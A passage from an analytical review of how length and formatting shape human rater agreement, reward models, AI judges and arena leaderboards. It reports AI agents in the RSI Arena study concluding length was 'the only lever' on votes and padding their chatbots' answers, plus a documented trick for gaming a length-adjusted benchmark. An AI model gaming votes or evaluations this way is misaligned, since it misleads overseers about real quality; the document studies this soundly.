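Style can account for less of the variance in real datasets than in the illustrations. When raters use a graded scale in similar ways, quadratic-weighted kappa is close to the correlation between their judgments, which is what $r$ measures. The kappas of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2 suggest that everything the raters shared accounted for roughly 27% and 39% of the variance. The true shares may be somewhat higher, because a coarse scale hides small differences. Style can account for only part of these shares, because they also include a shared preference for correct answers.

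Arena's style coefficients allow a rough estimate of how much shared taste in style raises agreement. A Bradley–Terry model in effect adds random noise with a variance of $\pi^2/3$, or 3.29, to each comparison. The length coefficient is 0.249 per standard deviation, so length contributes a variance of $0.249^2$, or 0.062, which is slightly under 2% of the total. Two voters who shared only this preference for length would agree 50.6% of the time. Including headers, bold passages and lists, and assuming that all four features always rise and fall together, raises the share of variance to about 3% and the agreement rate to 51%.

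On this estimate, shared taste in length and formatting explains only a small part of the average agreement between raters. But the estimate combines data from an arena with data from paid annotation, and it leaves out any style that Arena didn't count, such as humor or tone. The coefficients may also be too high or too low, because they come from ordinary votes. HelpSteer2 also suggests that length has a small effect. The correlation between an answer's length and its helpfulness score was only 0.08, so length accounted for less than 1% of the variation in scores.

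Style can matter much more for some pairs of answers. In Scale AI's data, the longer answer won about 77% of decided comparisons when it was 2,000 tokens longer. If every user had that chance of choosing it, two users would agree 65% of the time ($0.77^2 + 0.23^2$). A dataset full of such pairs would show far more agreement than a typical one.

Some of the disagreement between raters also comes from inconsistency rather than different values. In the repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had originally called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. Agreement between different people is unlikely to be higher than people's agreement with their own earlier choices.

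Ignoring ties, the same formula converts 68.0% into a correlation of about 0.54 between a person's two judgments. If MultiPref's raters were equally inconsistent, they would share about half of the stable part of their judgments (0.268/0.54). In HelpSteer2, the shared portion would be nearly three-quarters. These figures are only illustrative because the repeat test was small and used a different kind of comparison. But they show that kappa can be low even when raters share many stable preferences, whether about style, accuracy or values.

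### When style divides raters

In the model so far, both raters have the same taste in style. In Community Alignment, however, an estimated 18% of raters preferred paragraphs to lists. Two raters chosen at random would both prefer lists 67% of the time ($0.82^2$) and both prefer paragraphs 3% of the time ($0.18^2$), so their tastes would match about 70% of the time.

People don't always vote for the format they prefer, so the effect on votes is smaller. Suppose everyone chooses their preferred format 70% of the time and nothing else affects the vote. If all raters preferred lists, two of them would agree on 58% of pairs. With the 18% minority, they would agree on 53%. Lists would still win about 63% of votes, but agreement beyond chance would fall from 8 percentage points to 3.

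Whether a difference in format raises or lowers agreement depends on how much the raters agreed without it. In Movva and colleagues' results, the average slope for paragraphs was −0.37 and the spread between raters was 0.42. Squaring these gives a variance of 0.137 from the shared preference and 0.176 from individual differences, so about 44% of format's effect is shared. Adding a difference in format to a comparison therefore raises the correlation between raters if it was below 0.44 and lowers it if it was above. Differences in format would slightly raise agreement at the levels found in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, but would reduce it among raters who already agreed strongly about the content.

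Direct, practical suggestions had an average slope of 0.39 and a spread of only 0.22. About 76% of their effect is shared, so they would raise agreement in almost any dataset. No comparable estimate exists for length.

Arena's votes offer weak evidence that differences in style can make voters disagree. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analyzed 1.8 million of these votes and found that those between closely related models were more one-sided than the models' scores predicted. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. The researchers suggest that closely related models share most of their quirks, so voters compare them on the few details that differ.

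The researchers represented the quirks of two AI models' answers as normal errors, as the two-rater model does for two people. The more the quirks overlap, the smaller the random part of the comparison and the more often the stronger model wins. In both sets of votes for which the researchers had the answers, similarity in wording and formatting predicted one-sided votes better than similarity in meaning did. In the newer set, votes were less one-sided when the answers differed greatly in length.

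This would happen if some voters liked the longer answer and others disliked it, or if everyone preferred long answers to some questions and short answers to others. Bakshi and colleagues couldn't tell which with one vote per prompt. Related models also tied more often, in 43% to 44% of votes versus 35% for unrelated models, so similar answers don't simply produce more agreement.

### Measuring agreement with style held constant

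No published study appears to have recalculated agreement between raters after matching answers on style or removing their style differences. *JudgmentBench* came closest with its reversed-length test, but it reported how often the better legal answer won, not how often two lawyers agreed.

Its win rates can still illustrate how agreement might change. If every lawyer had the same chance of picking the better answer on every pair, two lawyers would agree 58% of the time at the original win rate of 70.3%, and 51% of the time at the 57.0% win rate estimated for answers of equal length. This 13-point fall in the win rate would remove nearly all the agreement beyond chance. Actual agreement would probably be higher at both win rates, because some pairs are easier than others.

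In the rewritten pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues, style was the main difference between the versions. Two raters agreed about 61% of the time when the versions differed in structure and about 44% of the time when they differed in length, though ties may have lowered the second figure. Both figures count a two-to-one split as one agreement among three pairs of raters and leave out cases without a majority. A shared liking for structure can evidently produce some agreement without any difference in content, but padding did not have this effect here.

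Researchers could start with the individual judgments in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which are public, and compare agreement on pairs that differ greatly in length and formatting with agreement on pairs that match. But answers of similar length may also be closer in quality, and so harder to choose between. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), a study of long research answers, found substantially higher agreement for three clearly distinct systems than for six that included several of similar quality. Lower agreement on matched pairs might therefore have nothing to do with style.

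An experiment would avoid this problem for formatting by having one group of raters judge the original answers and another judge the same answers with the formatting removed. If the second group agreed less, the formatting had raised agreement, and if it agreed more, the formatting had lowered it.

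## What happens when models are trained on these votes

Training also tests the three views, because it pushes a preference much further than a single vote does. If people value long, formatted answers for their own sake, a model trained to write more of them should keep pleasing people. If length and formatting only stand in for quality, training should overshoot, because the model can learn to write longer, more formatted answers without making them better. If tastes differ, a model trained on the average should suit the majority and annoy everyone else. The test is imperfect because training can also overshoot a genuine preference, since even people who like detail can get too much of it.

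### From a slight imbalance to much longer answers

Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 56% of the time. A reward model that accurately learns this preference will score the longer answer about 0.24 points higher on the Bradley–Terry scale. The reward model then scores the chatbot's answers during reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the chatbot writes eight equally good answers, the longest gets the highest score every time. A preference that changed a few votes in a hundred therefore consistently pushes the chatbot toward longer answers. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, which limits this effect.

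*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied this process on three datasets, using small Llama models that are now several generations old. WebGPT contains human choices between long answers to general questions. Stack contains answers from technical forums, ranked by upvotes. RLCD contains pairs of answers written by a language model, which was instructed to make one of them worse.

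| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens per answer, before and after training | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against the original model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
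| Win rate when length was the only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

In WebGPT, always picking the longer answer would match the raters only 55.7% of the time, yet length accounted for about half of the variation in the reward model's scores for answers to the same question (the square of a 0.72 correlation). Singhal and colleagues traced this to training, where the reward models scored the two answers in most pairs almost equally. When the scores did differ clearly, the longer answer mostly scored higher, even when the raters had chosen the shorter one.

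To find out how much of the reward gain came from length, the researchers sorted answers into groups 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after training within each group:

$$\text{share not explained by length} = \frac{\sum_b w_b\,(\bar r_b^{\text{after}} - \bar r_b^{\text{before}})}{\bar r^{\text{after}} - \bar r^{\text{before}}}$$

Here $w_b$ is the share of all answers in group $b$. If training had improved answers without lengthening them, the result would be near 100%. The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain because few answers from before training were as long as the answers after it. With a stronger penalty for diverging from the original model, the lengths overlapped more and the figure was 15%, so length still accounted for most of the gain.

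The last row of the table comes from a second experiment, in which the researchers replaced the reward model with a reward for being close to a target length. The resulting models did about as well as those trained on learned preferences. That looks like overshooting, but the win rates come from AI models imitating human raters, not from people, and these models may themselves favor length. The length reward also did more than add words. In WebGPT, it produced answers that averaged 118 tokens and beat the original model's 56% of the time. Picking the longest of eight answers from the original model raised the average to 141 tokens, but those answers won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for missing the target length discouraged repetition, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach it.

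### AI judges and length

The bias of AI judges matters because developers often use them in place of human voters. AlpacaEval, a popular test of this kind, uses a version of GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how easily a developer could exploit this bias. GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when told to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

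The researchers then fitted a regression with a term for length, much as Arena did a few months later, to estimate win rates if the answers were equally long. The range shrank to between 41.9% and 51.6%. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Arena had no style control at the time, so its ranking included any preference its voters had for length. If removing the AI judge's preference for length altogether brought its ranking closer to theirs, the judge had probably given length more weight than the voters did.

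*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) tested the judge for Arena-Hard, a benchmark built from difficult Arena prompts. The judge scored answers on style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness, and gave an overall verdict. Across models, the overall score correlated at 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness and 0.11 with conciseness. The style score may simply have followed the overall impression, so the researchers also altered one model's answers. Changing an important fact in each answer lowered the model's score by 13%. Compressing the answers, with instructions to keep every factual claim, lowered it by 63%, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96%. By contrast, the people in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment leaned towards the shorter of two versions.

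Feuer and colleagues also compared models before and after training on UltraFeedback, a set of preferences from an AI model. The world knowledge score is an average across tests with known answers.

| Starting model | Arena-Hard score | World knowledge | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

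The judge's scores for two of the models more than doubled while their knowledge fell slightly, as one would expect if training had mostly improved their style. But AI models supplied both the preferences and the verdicts, so this is evidence that training exaggerates the features AI judges treat as signs of quality. People might have rated the same answers lower.

### Whether larger reward models depend less on style

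If reward models rely on length because they can't learn anything subtler, more data and larger models should reduce that reliance. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Votes on the site favored longer answers and, less strongly, those with more Markdown. The reward models' predictions followed both features more closely than the votes did, but the difference shrank as the models and the training data grew.

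The reward models first learned the easy cases, where voters had preferred the longer answer. Early in training, one model was right on 82% of these pairs and on only 57% of pairs where voters had preferred the shorter answer. Its accuracy on the first group then stayed about the same, while its accuracy on the second kept rising. The researchers also had the reward models pick the best of 256 answers from a chatbot. The more training a reward model had, the shorter its picks became, and the largest model picked shorter answers than a smaller one.

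Part of the overshoot therefore comes from weak reward models rather than from the raters. A better model of the same votes depends less on length because it can predict when people preferred the shorter answer. But an accurate model of the votes will still reproduce any bias the raters have. The largest models also improved little at predicting Chatbot Arena votes as training went on. Adding style terms like Arena's noticeably improved those predictions, but made little difference for HelpSteer2's trained annotators. Arena voters seem to have rewarded style more than the forum's users did.

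### What AI agents did with people's votes

RSI Arena comes closest to a test with human voters throughout. In the first stage, in autumn 2026, Huang and colleagues gave ten AI agents six days each to turn the same NVIDIA base model into a chatbot. Visitors to a machine learning conference and to a website then compared the ten chatbots with one another and with NVIDIA Instruct, NVIDIA's own chat version of that model. The longer answer won 72% of the 999 decisive votes between answers of different lengths. The longer answer's share rose from 57% when the two were nearly equal in length to 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other.

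In the second stage, each agent received the records and votes from its own chatbot's battles, which numbered between 213 and 276 per chatbot, and had three more days to improve the chatbot. The instructions did not mention length. People then judged the new chatbots in a second arena, with NVIDIA Instruct as the common reference. The table shows six of the ten chatbots. The last column is calculated from the published ratings.

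| Agent that trained the chatbot | Median tokens per answer | Gap to NVIDIA Instruct, style-adjusted | Gap, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61 → 508 | −207 → −35 | −386 → −81 |
| Step 5 Preview | 326 → 322 | −160 → −62 | −246 → −155 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 342 → 460 | −92 → −24 | −199 → −102 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 269 → 375 | −156 → −96 | −269 → −214 |
| Kimi K3 | 394 → 468 | −112 → −125 | −220 → −205 |
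| GPT-6 Astra | 519 → 305 | +1 → +7 | −21 → −93 |

Eight of the ten chatbots narrowed their style-adjusted gap, and the median gain was 28 points. DeepSeek's chatbot gained the most. Its earlier answers were about 45 words long, and a fifth of them had fewer than 150 characters, so much of the extra length was probably useful. A little over half of its unadjusted gain remained after the adjustment for style, but that remainder may still include some effect of length. The estimated length coefficient was 0.17 in the first stage, where it was imprecise, and 0.39 in the second. If the true effect was closer to 0.39 in both stages, the first adjustment was too small and made the chatbot look further behind than it was.

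Step's chatbot gained 98 points without writing longer answers, while Kimi's wrote longer answers and lost points. Across all ten chatbots, the change in median length and the change in the adjusted gap have a rank correlation of about 0.61, just too low to distinguish from chance with so few models.

The Astra-trained chatbot is the most informative case. Its answers became two-fifths shorter, and it stayed level with NVIDIA Instruct on the adjusted ratings but fell from 21 points behind to 93 points behind on the unadjusted ones. In a short extra round at the end, NVIDIA Instruct won 39 of their 65 battles and the Astra-trained chatbot won 18. Many of the battles in that round used web search and did not count towards the ratings. Even so, voters preferred NVIDIA Instruct about twice as often, although the adjusted ratings put the two chatbots level. Whether those voters lost anything from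 the shorter answers depends on what was left out.

The agents' records show that some noticed what voters rewarded. One concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes and changed its chatbot's standing instructions and training answers to make it write more. Another chose between versions of its chatbot using a reward model, which it had measured to predict votes about as well as length alone. Agents also used the battles to fix real faults: repetition, unnecessary refusals and answers that stopped too early.

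The chatbots' scores on 12 benchmarks barely changed, and the changes were unrelated to those in the human ratings (a rank correlation of −0.19). DeepSeek's chatbot gained 172 points in the human ratings, but on the benchmarks it closed only 4 percentage points more of the gap between the base model and NVIDIA Instruct. MiniMax's gained 68 points in the human ratings and lost 18 percentage points on the benchmarks, mostly because it stopped ending answers in the format that the scoring programs read. Higher ratings without matching benchmark gains are consistent with overshooting, but also with people valuing complete answers, which the benchmarks don't measure.

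Huang and colleagues caution that the design does not isolate the effect of the votes, since the agents also had more time and computing power. MiniMax's agent did not train on its battles, yet its chatbot had the third-largest gain. The chatbots' answers were also not long enough to show when voters would tire of length. No chatbot had a median answer above 508 tokens in the second stage, and voters in that stage gave length at least as much weight as before.

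### Tuning to voters' taste

Companies can fit a model to voters without a reward model by entering several versions in an arena and releasing the one that does best. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place in Chatbot Arena, which puzzled users who found it no better than models ranked below it. The press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* notes that the version in the arena may have been a slightly different one, "optimized for conversationality". The disappointed users may never have used the version that voters liked, so their disappointment isn't evidence that people tire of its style. The experimental Maverick fell in the ranking when Arena adjusted for tone and emojis, which is evidence that its style had helped it win votes.

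Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had tested 27 private versions in the arena before the Llama 4 release. Their main objection was that a company that tests many versions and publishes only the best score benefits from luck. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts this benefit at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and adds that it disappears as new votes arrive. New votes correct for luck but not for preferences that voters share. LMArena also argues that any larger gain must come from real improvements, and that helping companies find their best model is good. This argument assumes that the qualities that win votes also make a model better, which is disputed.

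Singh and colleagues also trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere, which competes in the arena and employed many of the researchers. The copy trained without data from arena battles won 23.5% of Arena-Hard comparisons with a small Llama model. With 30% arena data the model won 42.7%, and with 70% it won 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, were slightly lower with arena data (64.4% and 65.9%, against 66.5%). LMArena replied that an AI model, not people, had judged the Arena-Hard comparisons. This objection is serious because the same benchmark's judge responded strongly to style in Feuer and colleagues' tests. The experiment also can't show how much of the improvement came from style and how much from familiarity with the questions. In the arena data that Cohere received, about 7% of one month's prompts appeared word for word in the next month's.

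### Remedies and what they assume

Adjusting scores, as Arena and AlpacaEval do, changes the ranking but not the models. A laboratory that follows the adjusted ranking has less reason to pad its models' answers. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that the adjustment assumes one wants to compare two models as if their answers had the same length, which someone who thinks fuller answers are better would not want.

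An adjustment can also create a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut most of a GPT-4 model's answers to a few characters and left intact only the good ones that were about as long as the competing answers. The regression attributed the losses to short length and raised the model's win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting how much the regression could attribute to length reduced the win rate to 12.2%.

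Correcting the reward model goes further, because it changes what chatbots learn to write. Singhal and colleagues balanced the training data by discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On the WebGPT dataset, the reward model then matched raters only 52.6% of the time, down from 61.5%, so the original had apparently learned little besides length. Balancing worked well on the Stack dataset, where the trained chatbot's answers averaged 148 tokens instead of 257 and AI judges preferred them 57% of the time. On the RLCD dataset, the reward model favored length almost as strongly as before.

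Balancing treats length as unrelated to quality, so, like style control, it can discard evidence of what people wanted. Correcting for any feature can lead to the same mistake. For example, Bharadwaj and colleagues' correction for structure seemed to move reward models away from a preference that people had.

Singhal and colleagues tried a correction that avoids that assumption. They added training pairs in which even a rejected answer to the right question beat a good answer to a different question. These pairs train the reward model to favor relevance without treating length as good or bad. On WebGPT data, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to 0.35, and accuracy rose slightly. Results for the resulting chatbots were mixed. AI judges preferred them to the standard version on Stack (58%), rated them about the same on WebGPT (49%) and liked them less on RLCD (44%). Training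 larger reward models on more data, as in *WorldPM*, requires similarly few assumptions, but it keeps any bias that the voters really have.

A chatbot could also let people set the length and format themselves, and developers could then train and rank models on how well they meet each request. This treats style as a matter of taste, which suits the disagreements over length and detail that Zhang and colleagues found. Dubois and colleagues' test shows that a one-sentence instruction can change a model's style considerably. But a fixed setting only works well if each person wants the same style for most questions, which they may not. The developer would also still choose the default, and many people never change a default. Nobody seems to have studied how people vote with such a setting in place. A trial could show whether people who ask for short answers still vote for long ones, and whether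 they stand by those votes after rereading both answers.
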